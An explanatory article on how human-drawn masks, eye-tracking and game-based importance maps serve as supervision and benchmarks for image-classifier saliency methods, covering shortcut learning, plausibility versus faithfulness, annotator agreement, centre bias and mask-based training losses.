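# Human-annotated saliency and segmentation masks as supervision for explanation methods

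## What does a human-drawn mask say about where a classifier should look?

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a label, such as the species of a bird or the presence of a disease. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn from large sets of labelled pictures. Because nobody writes down the rule a network learns, researchers have developed methods that estimate which parts of a picture contributed to the label. These methods usually produce a saliency map, also called an attribution map, which gives each pixel or region a score.

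People can produce maps of the same shape by outlining an object, painting over the parts that justify a label, or viewing the picture while a camera tracks their eyes. A mask is a yes-or-no marking of pixels, and a human importance map is a graded map of how often or how strongly people marked or viewed each part. Researchers use both to train classifiers and explanation methods, and to judge explanations. These uses depend on what the markings mean, which is less obvious than it looks.

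### A bird classifier and the water behind the bird

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset from CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds), a collection of photographs of 200 bird species with a pixel-level outline of every bird. They cut each bird out along its outline and pasted it onto a new background of either water (sea or lake) or land (forest). The classifier must label each bird as a "waterbird" (such as a gull, tern or duck) or a "landbird". In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land, so only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. After ordinary training, a standard network reached 97.3% accuracy on average, but 60.0% on its worst combination of bird and background.

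The water is a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses the word for decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. The word can also mean the feature that such a rule uses. Waterbirds is still used as a benchmark, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports results on it and on a version with corrected labels.

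A drop in accuracy from 97% to 60% is good evidence that the background matters, though part of the drop may come from having so few examples of the rare combinations. Because the accuracy figures describe groups of pictures, they can't be used to tell which pixels produced the answer for a single photograph of a tern over a lake.

A saliency map addresses that. In the general definition of Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, it assigns every location a signed score for its contribution to the evidence for a given class. There are many ways to compute the score. The input gradient, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied to large image classifiers, uses the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel:

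$$M_{ij}=\max_{c}\left|\frac{\partial S_y(I)}{\partial I_{ijc}}\right|$$

Here $S_y(I)$ is the network's score for class $y$ on image $I$, and $I_{ijc}$ is the value of colour channel $c$ at pixel $(i,j)$. A large value in the map means a tiny change to that pixel would change the score a lot. One backward pass through the network yields the whole map.

Grad-CAM, by Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, works further inside the network. A convolutional network turns the picture into a stack of coarse grids, called feature maps, each of which responds to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM weights each grid $A^k$ by the average gradient of the class score over its $Z$ cells, adds the weighted grids together, and keeps only the positive part (the ReLU function sets negative values to zero):

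$$L^{y}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^{y}A^k\Big),\qquad \alpha_k^{y}=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

Selvaraju and colleagues discard the map's negative values because they probably belong to other classes in the picture. In the networks they mainly studied, the map has only 14 × 14 cells, so one cell can easily cover both the tip of a bird's bill and the water next to it.

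If the classifier relies on the lake, both methods should give the lake high scores, but neither formula guarantees it. The input gradient measures the effect of very small changes to the picture, and *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) points out that it can be too small to be informative when the classifier is far from changing its answer.

### Four meanings of a marked region

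The most familiar way to mark a Common Tern, one of the CUB species, in a photograph is to outline it. The outline records where the bird is, from bill to tail, including every plain feather in between, and a person can draw it without knowing what a tern is.

*Human Attention in Fine-grained Classification* (Rong, Xu and colleagues, 2021) used an eye tracker to record where people looked in every photograph in CUB. The 25 participants had no special knowledge of birds, and five of them viewed each photograph. They compared pictures of two similar species for as long as they liked, then saw a new photograph for three seconds and chose which of the two species it showed. Rong and colleagues turned every fixation into a soft round blob, weighted by its duration, and added the blobs up to make a map. The map for our tern would therefore be patchy inside the bird and would spill over its edges,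 partly because of the blur. Gaze can also differ from a classifier's saliency within the bird. In one of the paper's examples, viewers concentrated on white feathers on a black wing, while the classifier's saliency maps gave most weight to the yellow head.

Masks can also record what people judge diagnostic, which depends on the classes being compared. Deng, Krause and Fei-Fei (2013) studied this in *Fine-Grained Crowdsourcing for Fine-Grained Recognition* with an online game called Bubbles. The player sees examples of two species and a heavily blurred picture of one of them, and can click to reveal small discs in full detail. Players lose points for each disc and many more for a wrong answer. They often uncovered the black patch on a Common Tern's head when the alternative was Herring Gull, but less often when it was Arctic Tern, which has the same patch and differs in the tip of the bill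 and the length of the tail. The mask for the same photograph therefore changed with the alternative. It would have to change again for the Waterbirds dataset, which counts all three species as waterbirds, because features that separate one waterbird from another do not help to tell waterbirds from landbirds.

Finally, a marking can show what is enough to recognise the object. Bubbles comes close to measuring this: in over 90% of successful games, the player revealed less than 10% of the box around the bird. But the player could also see the blurred silhouette, so the revealed discs were enough only in combination with it. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* describes a stricter experiment, which cropped or coarsened photographs step by step until more than half of the participants failed to name the object. Between the smallest crop that most people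 recognised and the largest crop that most did not, the share of people who succeeded fell by 0.71 on average. For machine vision algorithms the drop on the same crops was only 0.14, so the threshold for people is evidently not the threshold for machines.

A diagnostic region is not always sufficient. For example, a black bill tip can distinguish two terns without being enough to identify a tern among 200 species. The two kinds of region are easy to confuse because Bubbles yields something of both. Several separate regions may also each be sufficient, in which case a mask of one gives no reason to ignore the others.

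DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, notes in its online catalogue of ways to evaluate explanations that researchers often repurpose existing segmentation masks and bounding boxes to approximate human reasoning. An outline is a sensible substitute for testing whether a classifier relies on the water, but a poor one for testing whether it has learned what distinguishes a tern. Annotations of each kind also vary with the instructions annotators receive and how far the annotators agree.

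### A mask as a prior

Many different rules can fit the same training set. Ross and colleagues show this with two classes of artificial 5×5-pixel images. In one class, the four corner pixels share a colour and the three top-middle pixels all have different colours; in the other, neither condition holds. Either condition alone is enough to classify every image correctly. Their network learned the corner rule every time they trained it from a new random start. When they marked the corners as irrelevant and penalised large input gradients there, the network switched to the other rule.

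The labels could not have caused that switch, because they were equally consistent with both rules. In this sense, a mask acts as a prior, a preference among possible rules that comes from outside the labelled data. For the Waterbirds classifier, the outline disfavours rules that depend on the background without ruling out any that depend on the bird. In *Modeling Annotators*, Zaidan and Eisner (2008) take the idea almost literally. They assume that the annotator knows the model's correct parameters and chooses what to highlight based on them, with some randomness, so a learner can infer the parameters from the highlights.

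The outline doesn't show how a classifier should use the pixels inside it. A classifier could stay within the outline and rely on bill shape, overall size, or a crude rule that pale birds are waterbirds, which would be another shortcut. Ross and colleagues' penalty reflects this limit. They could have pushed gradients up in relevant areas or down in irrelevant ones, and they chose to push down because nobody knows in advance how large the gradient at a relevant pixel should be. An outline can also be drawn slightly too wide and include some of the lake. They made the penalty soft because human markings may be imprecise.

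Some researchers read more than this into an annotation. In *VISFIS*, Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) train a model that answers questions about images to answer correctly from the marked region alone, to be uncertain when it receives only the unmarked region, and to give little importance to unmarked features. A mask can justify one of these demands without justifying the others. Suppose the mask on the tern covers only the head. The head may well be enough to identify the bird, so it is reasonable to demand a correct answer from it. It isn't reasonable to demand uncertainty when the head is removed, because the tail and wings are still visible and a good classifier might recognise the tern from those. That demand makes much more sense if the mask outlines the whole bird.

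In machine learning, the practice of marking reasons as well as labels began with text. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, asked annotators to highlight the phrases that made a film review positive or negative. The researchers then deleted highlighted phrases to make "contrast" reviews, and required the classifier to be less confident about these than about the originals. Accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%, though highlighting roughly doubled the time per review for three of the four annotators. Training on the highlighted phrases alone did worse than training on reviews with those phrases removed, so the rationales were useful but could not replace the full text. Zaidan and colleagues also foresaw that this method would be harder to apply to images. If an annotator highlights the crossing of the lines in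 a handwritten 8 to distinguish it from a 0, it is unclear how to remove the crossing, since painting it white or black creates a new shape.

### Plausible explanations and faithful ones

A saliency map can fail by being implausible or by being unfaithful. Most later work distinguishes the two as Jacovi and Goldberg did in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). Plausibility is "how convincing the interpretation is to humans", and faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process. These definitions come from research on language but apply unchanged to images, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) still adopts them.

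Suppose the Waterbirds classifier bases its decision on the lake. A map that highlights the lake is then faithful but implausible. Most people would rightly call the lake a bad reason, but the fault is in the classifier, not the map. A map that highlights the tern is plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that the second kind may be the worst case when the explanation informs a high-stakes decision. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but false account of how the model reached it.

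They conclude that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human judgement. A person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Correct labels supplied by people are suspect for a similar reason. They reflect what people think the model should do, but an explanation should also account for the model's mistakes. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) had made much the same argument about images in *RISE*. A classifier may use grass to detect cows or a road to detect cars, and a map that correctly shows this would score poorly against human-drawn boxes.

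Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies the model, so it loses information, and it is always possible to find some input on which it fails. It is more useful to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input.

### Measuring agreement with people and with the model

Measures of plausibility compare the saliency map with the human annotation. For masks, the usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two regions share divided by the area that either covers. A saliency map is graded, so it is first reduced to the pixels above some cutoff. If the tern's outline covers 12,000 pixels and the map picks out 900, all on the head, the IoU is 900/12,000, or 0.075, even though every highlighted pixel lies on the bird. A map that covers the whole bird plus 8,000 pixels of lake scores 12,000/20,000,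 or 0.60.

If we instead compare the head map with a diagnostic mask of 1,000 pixels around the head, and the map covers 850 of them, the union is 1,050 pixels and the IoU is 0.81. The IoU changes because the annotation means something different, even though the map is the same. Simonyan and colleagues noticed early on that a saliency map may capture only the most discriminative part of an object, so low overlap with an outline doesn't necessarily count against the map or the classifier.

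Graded annotations need a different measure, usually Spearman's rank correlation, which Ying and colleagues use to measure plausibility. It compares only the order of the scores. With $n$ regions, no ties, and a difference $d$ between the two ranks of each region, it equals $1-6\sum d^2/(n(n^2-1))$. Suppose a person ranks five regions as head, tail, wing, water, trees, and the saliency map orders them as water, head, wing, tail, trees. The squared differences add up to 14, so the correlation is 1 − 84/120, or 0.30, which is positive even though the map's top region, water, is the shortcut.

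Measuring faithfulness requires testing the classifier itself. Petsiuk and colleagues introduced two tests. The deletion test removes pixels in order of saliency, highest first, and records the classifier's probability for the class after each step. If the map correctly identifies the pixels that mattered, the probability falls quickly and the area under the curve is small. The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred version of the picture and restores the pixels in the same order, so a large area is better. Both scores lie between 0 and 1. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) gives the usual interpretation, that a high insertion score with a low deletion score indicates a faithful explanation.

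If a classifier relies on the lake, a map that ranks the lake first should do better on deletion than one that ranks the tern first, whichever map an annotator prefers. This independence from annotators makes deletion and insertion tests attractive, but they have weaknesses. A picture with holes in it is unlike anything in the training set. Petsiuk and colleagues mention that an oval patch restored onto a plain canvas may look like a balloon to the classifier, so they start insertion from a blurred image. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion because its early steps stay close to the original picture, and reports that insertion favours spread-out maps while deletion favours sharp ones. The tests also assume that the parts of the input contribute independently, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg spell out without endorsing. If the lake and the bird would each be enough for a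 confident "waterbird", blanking out the lake changes almost nothing, and the test misses that the classifier was using it.

These measures matter differently for the three uses of human annotations. The first is to train the classifier so that its predictions depend on the marked regions, as with the penalty of Ross and colleagues. The second is to train the explainer, the component that produces the saliency map or a written justification. This can make explanations look more human while the classifier still uses the lake, and Jacovi and Goldberg note that an explainer trained on human explanations is not guaranteed to be faithful. The third is to score the explainer. Stefani and colleagues, for instance, compare the saliency maps of several current architectures with the gaze maps for CUB, and don't use the gaze data in training. They treat gaze as ground truth and speak of "fidelity"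 to it, but in Jacovi and Goldberg's terms they are measuring plausibility. In DFKI's catalogue, too, human annotations test plausibility, and testing fidelity to the model requires artificial data built so that each label has only one valid reason.

Plausibility alone appears to do little to improve a classifier. Ying and colleagues found that their models' predictions were more accurate when the explanations were both plausible and faithful, but not when they were plausible and unfaithful.

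## How are the annotations collected, and how far do annotators agree?

The annotators' instructions and tools determine whether a mask shows where the object is, where people look, or what they consider diagnostic. The cheapest protocols have produced hundreds of thousands of maps, while those that need specialists or laboratory equipment have usually produced a few thousand at most.

### Outlines and boxes

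An annotator drawing outlines receives a category name and traces every object that belongs to it. A bounding box is quicker to draw and needs only four numbers, but it always includes some background. Even an ellipse that touches all four sides of its box fills only 79% of it (π/4), and a tern with spread wings fills much less. For the Waterbirds classifier, a box would mark a good deal of the lake as relevant.

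Annotators don't have to judge what matters for the label in either task, so they have little to disagree about except where the edge runs. The bias comes from the list of categories. *SALICON* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2015) recorded where people looked in photographs of everyday scenes from COCO (Common Objects in Context), which outlines every object on a fixed list. People looked mostly at faces, but the outlines cover whole persons. They also looked at text, pictures, doors and windows, which had no outlines because they weren't on the list.

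### Painting the regions that matter

Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, asked annotators to judge importance directly. They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and told them to draw a loop around the "salient area(s)" that explain the target object. Ten people marked each of 1,100 photographs, most from the object-detection dataset PASCAL VOC and 100 from ImageNet. Each batch of twelve pictures, including two for practice and attention checks, paid $0.40. Ten people's marks on one photograph therefore cost about $0.40 in wages, and the intended rate of $10 an hour implies roughly 12 seconds per picture.

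The researchers then combined the ten binary masks into one importance map, in which each pixel's value reflects how many people included it. On animals, the face is usually brighter than the rest of the body, a difference that a plain outline can't show.

They also clipped every map to an exact outline of the object, drawn by two of them, to remove slips of the hand. But clipping also removes anything annotators deliberately marked outside the object. If an annotator circled the rails because they thought the rails helped to explain "train", the finished map leaves them out. The maps can therefore show which parts of an object people value, but they can't be evidence that people ignore the background.

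The wording of the instruction can also affect the masks. In an earlier version, *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning*, Mohseni and Ragan (2018) asked ten people to use a tablet and stylus to mark the area most important for recognising the object, or the part without which they could not recognise it. These requests differ because the most important part, such as a tern's head, may not be indispensable. Two annotators who agree about the tern could therefore produce different masks by following different halves of the instruction.

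### Sharpening a blurred picture

Annotators who paint on a sharp photograph have to guess which parts another viewer would need to see. Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016), in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, tried to measure this instead. Their annotators saw a blurred photograph with a question about it, such as how many players are visible, and rubbed the mouse over the places they wanted to see better. Each pass sharpened a place a little more, and the importance map records how much they sharpened each place.

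They tested three versions of the task. In the first, people had to find the answer themselves, and they often stopped too early. Someone might uncover two players, answer "2" and never find the third. The second version gave people the answer and asked them to sharpen only as much of the picture as another person would need to work it out. The third also showed them the original sharp photograph. A new group then tried to answer the questions from the partly sharpened pictures. They were right 75.2% of the time with pictures from the first version, 78.7% with the second and 71.2% with the third, compared with 80.0% with the original photographs.

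The third version did worst even though its annotators had the most information. Das and colleagues think the task was counterintuitive because people had to imagine a viewer who lacked the picture they could see themselves. Annotators who paint regions are in much the same position, so this result is a reason to be cautious about painting protocols too.

The researchers chose the second version and collected maps for 58,475 training questions and 1,374 validation questions from about 800 workers. They called the dataset VQA-HAT (VQA for visual question answering, HAT for human attention). Mechanical Turk pays by the task, so workers had a reason to limit how much they sharpened. But they still had to search for the relevant regions, and *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets to Validate Absolute and Relative Position* (2025) notes that sharpening irrelevant regions along the way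 adds noise. The maps can also miss relevant regions because, as in the Bubbles game, people could make out some of them through the blur.

The maps aren't the smallest possible either. Das and colleagues point out that any region containing a sufficient region is itself sufficient, and that people can usually still answer after someone blacks out scattered pixels. They conclude that a "necessary" map is ill-posed at the level of pixels.

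### Tracking the eyes or the mouse

Eye tracking requires the least effort from annotators, who are often told only to look, but the equipment is expensive. Jiang and colleagues reported in 2015 that a research eye tracker cost $30,000 to $80,000, and that the largest eye-tracking dataset they knew of had 6,270 images and only five viewers.

Their alternative, SALICON, uses an ordinary mouse. The picture is sharp at the cursor and grows blurrier away from it, roughly as human vision does away from the centre of gaze. The relative resolution at a visual angle $\theta$ from the cursor is

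$$R=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\theta},\qquad \alpha=2.5^\circ$$

so it falls to half at 2.5 degrees, or about 19 pixels in their setup. Participants had five seconds per picture and could move the cursor wherever they wanted to look. The researchers discarded the fastest half of the cursor samples, which correspond to jumps between places, then pooled and blurred the rest. Sixty Mechanical Turk workers viewed each of 10,000 COCO photographs.

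Mouse tracking was checked against eye tracking on 700 other photographs that already had eye-tracking data. Maps were scored on how well they predicted where people fixated, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Other people's eye movements scored about 0.89 and the mouse maps about 0.86, so mouse tracking is a good substitute for eye tracking during free viewing. It does worse in complicated scenes, where viewers also agree less with each other, and it tends to miss small, distant text.

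Gaze may not show what people use to classify a picture. Müller, Dürschmidt and colleagues (2023), in *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas*, give several reasons. People can grasp the category of a scene at a glance, so they may never fixate on the evidence that decided it. They tend to look at faces whatever the task. They also fixate on places while searching, including those where they expected to find something and didn't.

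One experiment collected human maps in three ways: normal gaze during categorisation, deliberate pointing with the eyes, and manual selection of areas. It then measured how closely each set matched a network's Grad-CAM maps. Manual selection gave the closest match for single objects. Normal gaze gave the poorest match for indoor scenes, and all three procedures matched equally poorly for landscapes. The measured similarity between human and network attention therefore depends partly on how the human maps were collected.

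### Marks made by radiologists

Medical images need specialist annotators, and hand-drawn marks are scarce. Bigolin Lanfredi, Zhang and colleagues (2022) report in *REFLACX, a dataset of reports and eye-tracking data for localization of abnormalities* that ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,200 chest X-rays, has boxes around abnormalities for only 880 of them. To obtain locations as a by-product of ordinary work, they had five radiologists dictate reports as they would in a clinic while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. This produced 3,032 recordings of 2,616 X-rays.

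After each dictation, the radiologists also chose the abnormalities from a list, drew an ellipse around each one and rated their certainty on a five-point scale from under 10% to over 90%. These annotations are meant to validate the gaze data, and the researchers don't expect anyone to collect them on a large scale. Gaze recording also required work from an experimenter, who recalibrated the tracker at least every 25 cases in the main phase.

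A radiologist dictating a full report looks over the whole chest, so the raw gaze map gives little information about any single finding. *Localization supervision of chest x-ray classifiers using label-specific eye-tracking annotation* uses the timing of the dictation to separate the gaze data by finding. For each finding, the method adds up the fixations in a time window around the mention. The candidate windows began at different points, such as 2.5, 5 or 7.5 seconds before the mention, but no earlier than the previous sentence. A window that is too short can miss the moment when the radiologist looked at the finding, and one that is too long includes gaze directed at something else.

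### ClickMe and its two-player predecessor

The largest of these datasets came from a game. Linsley, Eberhardt and colleagues designed that game's predecessor, Clicktionary, for two players (*What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?*, 2017). The "teacher" sees a photograph and paints over parts of it, and the "student" sees only those parts on a blank canvas and types the name of the object. Pairs score better when they need fewer painted patches.

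The rules prevent several ways of distorting the measurement. Once the teacher clicks, patches of 18 × 18 pixels keep appearing under the cursor until the student answers correctly or skips the picture. Each patch must touch the previous one, so the teacher can't scatter patches over the whole picture. The canvas starts blank because starting with a blurred picture, as in Bubbles, would make it unclear how much the student had learned from the blur.

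The game needed two players online at the same time, and it never covered more than a few hundred images. In *Learning What and Where to Attend*, Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues (2018) therefore replaced one player, the student, with a neural network and called the new game ClickMe. The player sees an ImageNet photograph labelled with its category and paints the parts that are most informative for recognising it. The cursor leaves a trail of 14 × 14-pixel "bubbles". The network sees only the painted areas, in larger patches of 21 × 21 pixels. The round ends when the correct category is among the network's top five guesses, or after 7 seconds. Players earn points for the time left.

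Between February and September 2017, 1,235 players took part, and the top scorers in 25 contests won gift cards. Players completed 380 images each on average and produced 472,946 maps of 196,499 images, an average of only 2.4 maps per image. On animals they nearly always painted the face, even on snakes, and on vehicles they favoured the front, the wheels and the cockpit.

Because players earn their points from a network, they might have learned to paint what helps the network rather than what helps a person. The maps would then partly reflect what the network uses, and training another network on them would be circular.

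Linsley and colleagues give several reasons to think players didn't adapt their annotations to the network. Players never saw which patches the network received, and with 380 rounds spread over 1,000 categories they had little chance to learn how the network responded. The 200 most active players did not improve with practice. The network recognised 53.64% of their images in the first half of their rounds and 53.61% in the second. The researchers also put ten images from Clicktionary into ClickMe. The maps from the two games had a rank correlation of 0.59, about the same as the 0.55 between two separate Clicktionary experiments.

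There is good evidence that players didn't deliberately adapt to the network, although the comparison with human partners is weaker because it rests on ten images. Even without such adaptation, the network partly determines how much of a picture a ClickMe map covers, because its answer ends the round. A picture that the network recognises quickly gets only a few bubbles, while a difficult one is painted for the full 7 seconds. This is true even if the player alone chose where to begin. The researchers kept the maps from failed rounds, about half of the total, so the dataset isn't restricted to pictures that the network recognised in time.

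### Do the painted parts suffice for people?

ClickMe annotations reflect which parts of an image players believe are informative. To test this belief, Linsley and colleagues showed 120 other people partly hidden photographs and asked whether each contained an animal. Each photograph appeared for 400 milliseconds, and participants had 550 milliseconds in total to press a key. Half of the participants saw the parts ranked highest in ClickMe maps, and the other half saw the parts ranked highest in SALICON maps, with scrambled texture everywhere else.

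The ClickMe group reached its best accuracy with 40% of the ClickMe features visible, or 6% of the picture's pixels. The SALICON group needed as much as 63% of the SALICON features, and reached its best accuracy only with the whole picture visible. The parts of a picture that people paint as informative are evidently more useful for quick recognition than the parts they look at when they have no task.

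The test is easier than it sounds, though, because the animals were birds, zebras, elephants and cats, while the other pictures showed tables, couches, refrigerators and umbrellas. ClickMe players favour faces, and a face is nearly all someone needs to report an animal. Seeing 6% of the pixels might not be enough to tell one species of tern from another. An algorithm also reshaped the players' maps before the experiment showed them. It started from the most important pixel and grew a connected region that favoured high-scoring pixels, so that scattered patches wouldn't put either group at a disadvantage.

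### How far annotators agree

Linsley and colleagues compared the ClickMe maps of two randomly chosen players for the same image, after blurring both. The rank correlation averaged 0.58 over 10,000 images. In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) repeatedly split the players into two random halves and compared the halves, which gave 0.66. They use this figure as the human ceiling, so a network counts as 50% aligned if its maps correlate with human maps at 0.33. For VQA-HAT, the correlation between people who answered the same question was 0.623. Clicktionary's three experiments gave correlations of 0.88, 0.79 and 0.85 between random halves.

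Annotators agree much less when they are given different tasks. Clicktionary and SALICON maps of the same photographs had a correlation of only 0.14, although the maps within each dataset were consistent with one another. Both sets of maps are valid, because Clicktionary participants were helping a partner name an object, while SALICON participants were looking around the image.

These figures are for everyday objects that every annotator can recognise, whereas radiologists also disagree about whether there is anything to mark. In two preliminary rounds, all five REFLACX radiologists read the same X-rays, 59 in the first and 50 in the second. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues measured agreement on whether a finding was present with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. In the first round it was 0.56 for an enlarged heart, 0.34 for atelectasis (collapsed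 lung tissue), 0.22 for pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs) and 0.03 for thickened airway walls.

They also disagreed about location. The average IoU of their ellipses was 0.75 for an enlarged heart, but 0.29 for atelectasis, 0.36 for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) and 0.25 for oedema. If two ellipses are the same size, an IoU of 0.29 means that each shares about 45% of its area with the other. Part of the disagreement must come from the tool, because hazy patches, unlike the heart, have no clear edges, so an ellipse fits them poorly.

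Between the two rounds, the radiologists discussed the worst cases and received written instructions, and the researchers simplified the list of findings. Kappa rose from 0.36 to 0.50 for consolidation, but fell from 0.34 to 0.25 for atelectasis and from 0.22 to 0.10 for oedema. These changes are uncertain because the samples are small. The radiologists still disagreed after receiving better instructions, and much of the disagreement is probably because competent people read some X-rays differently.

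### Centre bias

Some agreement between annotators comes from centre bias, a surplus of marks near the middle of the picture, rather than from the picture's content. Photographers put their subject in the middle, and viewers tend to look there first. The procedure can add to the bias. In the laboratory version of SALICON's task, for example, the cursor jumped to the centre whenever a new picture appeared. Centre bias makes even maps of unrelated pictures correlate. When two ClickMe players painted different images, their maps still had an average correlation of 0.18.

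The effect is larger in VQA-HAT. Das and colleagues made an artificial map that favours the centre and ignores both the picture and the question, and it correlated with the human maps at 0.458. Maps from two people who answered the same question correlated at 0.623, which is less impressive given that baseline. A model that predicts where people look in free viewing, without using the question, scored 0.497, while the best question-answering network scored 0.264. A higher correlation with the human maps therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model understands the question better.

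To remove centre bias, they dropped every human map with a positive correlation to the centre map. On the remaining maps, the free-viewing model fell to −0.063 and the best question-answering network to 0.114. This remedy is rather crude, because it keeps only the maps that avoid the middle, and any method that favours the middle will do badly on them. The network's 0.114 is still informative, because it can't come from centre bias.

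To control for centre bias without discarding any maps, Fel and colleagues averaged the ClickMe maps into one and scored it against each individual human map, as if it were a network's explanation. Only 42 of the 84 networks they tested scored higher. Jiang and colleagues instead built the correction into their score, which measures how well a map separates the places people fixated in one picture from the places they fixated in others. A map therefore gets no credit for favouring the middle. Without some control of this kind, an alignment score partly measures how well a saliency map matches photographers' habit of centring their subjects. A network trained to match the human maps could likewise do so partly by favouring the middle of the frame.

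### What averaging hides

Most human importance maps are averages over several people, and averages agree better than individuals do. If two single maps have a correlation of $r$, and people differ only by random variation around one shared map, then two averages of $k$ maps each have a correlation of

$$r_k=\frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

Clicktionary's first experiment had 23 pairs of players, so each half of the split contained 11 or 12 maps of an image. If the maps from two pairs correlate at $r=0.40$, the Spearman-Brown formula with $k=11$ maps per half gives a split-half correlation of 0.88, which is the reported figure. The formula strictly applies to ordinary correlations and is only a rough guide for rank correlations. Still, a split-half value of 0.88 is compatible with quite modest agreement between any two pairs, and it can't be compared directly with ClickMe's 0.58 for single players.

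The assumption that annotators share one map can also be false. Suppose 20 birdwatchers mark what distinguishes a Common Tern from an Arctic Tern, and ten mark only the bill while the other ten mark only the tail. Two people from different groups would have no marked pixels in common, yet random halves of the 20 would produce nearly identical averages, with the bill and the tail each at about 0.5. The split-half correlation would be high even though the average matched nobody's judgement. The average would also be the same if all 20 had been unsure and had picked one part at random.

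Clicktionary shows a mild form of this. Linsley and colleagues separated the pairs who needed few patches from those who needed many, and the two groups' maps were visibly different. The efficient pairs concentrated on a few spots and agreed with each other more closely (0.94 against 0.89 in the first experiment). The researchers acknowledge that averaging may discard important information.

Averaging X-ray annotations can hide what radiologists disagree about. If two of five radiologists outline a patch and three see nothing there, the averaged map has a value of 0.4. The map can have the same value near the edge of a finding that all five recognize but outline differently. A training procedure that receives only the average can't distinguish disagreement about whether a finding is present from disagreement about its border, so it is worth keeping the individual annotations.

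| Protocol | Annotator's task | What it records | Scale and cost | Main bias | Agreement, where measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outline or box | Trace or enclose each object of a named category | Yes or no per pixel, or four numbers | No special equipment; slow for fine outlines | All parts count equally; boxes include background | |
| Layered painting (Mohseni and colleagues) | Circle the areas that explain the object | How many of ten people chose each pixel | 1,100 images; about $0.40 in wages per image | Clipping removes all background | |
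| Sharpening (VQA-HAT) | Sharpen as little as another person would need to answer | Amount of sharpening at each place | 59,849 question-image pairs; about 800 online workers | Traces of search; no credit for what the blur reveals | 0.623 between people |
| Eye tracking | Look freely, or classify the picture | Position and duration of fixations | $30,000–80,000 per tracker in 2015 | Faces, the centre and search; misses what people grasp at a glance | |
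| Mouse tracking (SALICON) | Move a sharp spot over a blurred picture | Cursor positions, pooled over 60 people | 10,000 images; an ordinary mouse | As for gaze; also misses small text | Predicts fixations almost as well as other people's gaze (0.86 against 0.89) |
| Two-player game (Clicktionary) | Reveal parts until a partner names the object | Painted patches, averaged over pairs | A few hundred images; about $8 an hour | Depends on the skill of the pair | 0.79–0.88 between halves |
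| Game with a network (ClickMe) | Paint informative parts within 7 seconds | Painted bubbles | 196,499 images; prizes for top scorers | Faces and fronts; the network's answer ends the round | 0.58 between two players; 0.66 between halves |
| Radiologists (REFLACX) | Dictate a report, then draw ellipses | Gaze, speech, ellipses and certainty | 2,616 X-rays; five specialists and an eye tracker | Gaze covers the whole chest; ellipses fit hazy findings poorly | IoU 0.75 for an enlarged heart, 0.25–0.37 for several lung findings |

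## How is a mask turned into a training signal?

A network learns by adjusting its weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are on the training pictures. Explanation supervision usually adds a term that depends on the mask:

$$L=L_{\text{class}}+\lambda\,L_{\text{mask}}$$

Here $L_{\text{class}}$ is the ordinary classification loss and $\lambda$ is the weight on the mask term. That term can penalise saliency outside the mask, reward a larger share of saliency inside it, or measure the distance between the saliency map and a graded human map. Another approach trains the network on images whose unmarked parts have been changed, so that relying on those parts gives wrong answers. This approach doesn't use saliency maps.

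### Penalising saliency outside the mask

Ross and colleagues minimise a loss with three terms:

$$L=-\sum_n\log\hat y_{n,c_n}+\lambda_1\sum_{n,d}A_{nd}\,g_{nd}^2+\lambda_2\|\theta\|^2,\qquad g_{nd}=\sum_k\frac{\partial\log\hat y_{nk}}{\partial x_{nd}}$$

The first term rewards correct predictions, where $\hat y_{nk}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$ for example $n$ and $c_n$ is the correct class. The last term is weight decay, which keeps the network's weights $\theta$ small. The middle term penalises the network for relying on irrelevant inputs. The gradient $g_{nd}$ measures how strongly the log-probabilities, summed over all classes, respond to a small change in input $d$. The mask $A_{nd}$ is 1 where that input is irrelevant and 0 elsewhere, so it is the reverse of an outline, with 1 on the lake and 0 on the tern.

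If $A$ is zero for a picture, the middle term vanishes, so pictures without annotations can stay in the training set. If $A$ is 1 everywhere, the term shrinks all the gradients, which can help a network generalise even though such a mask contains no information about the picture.

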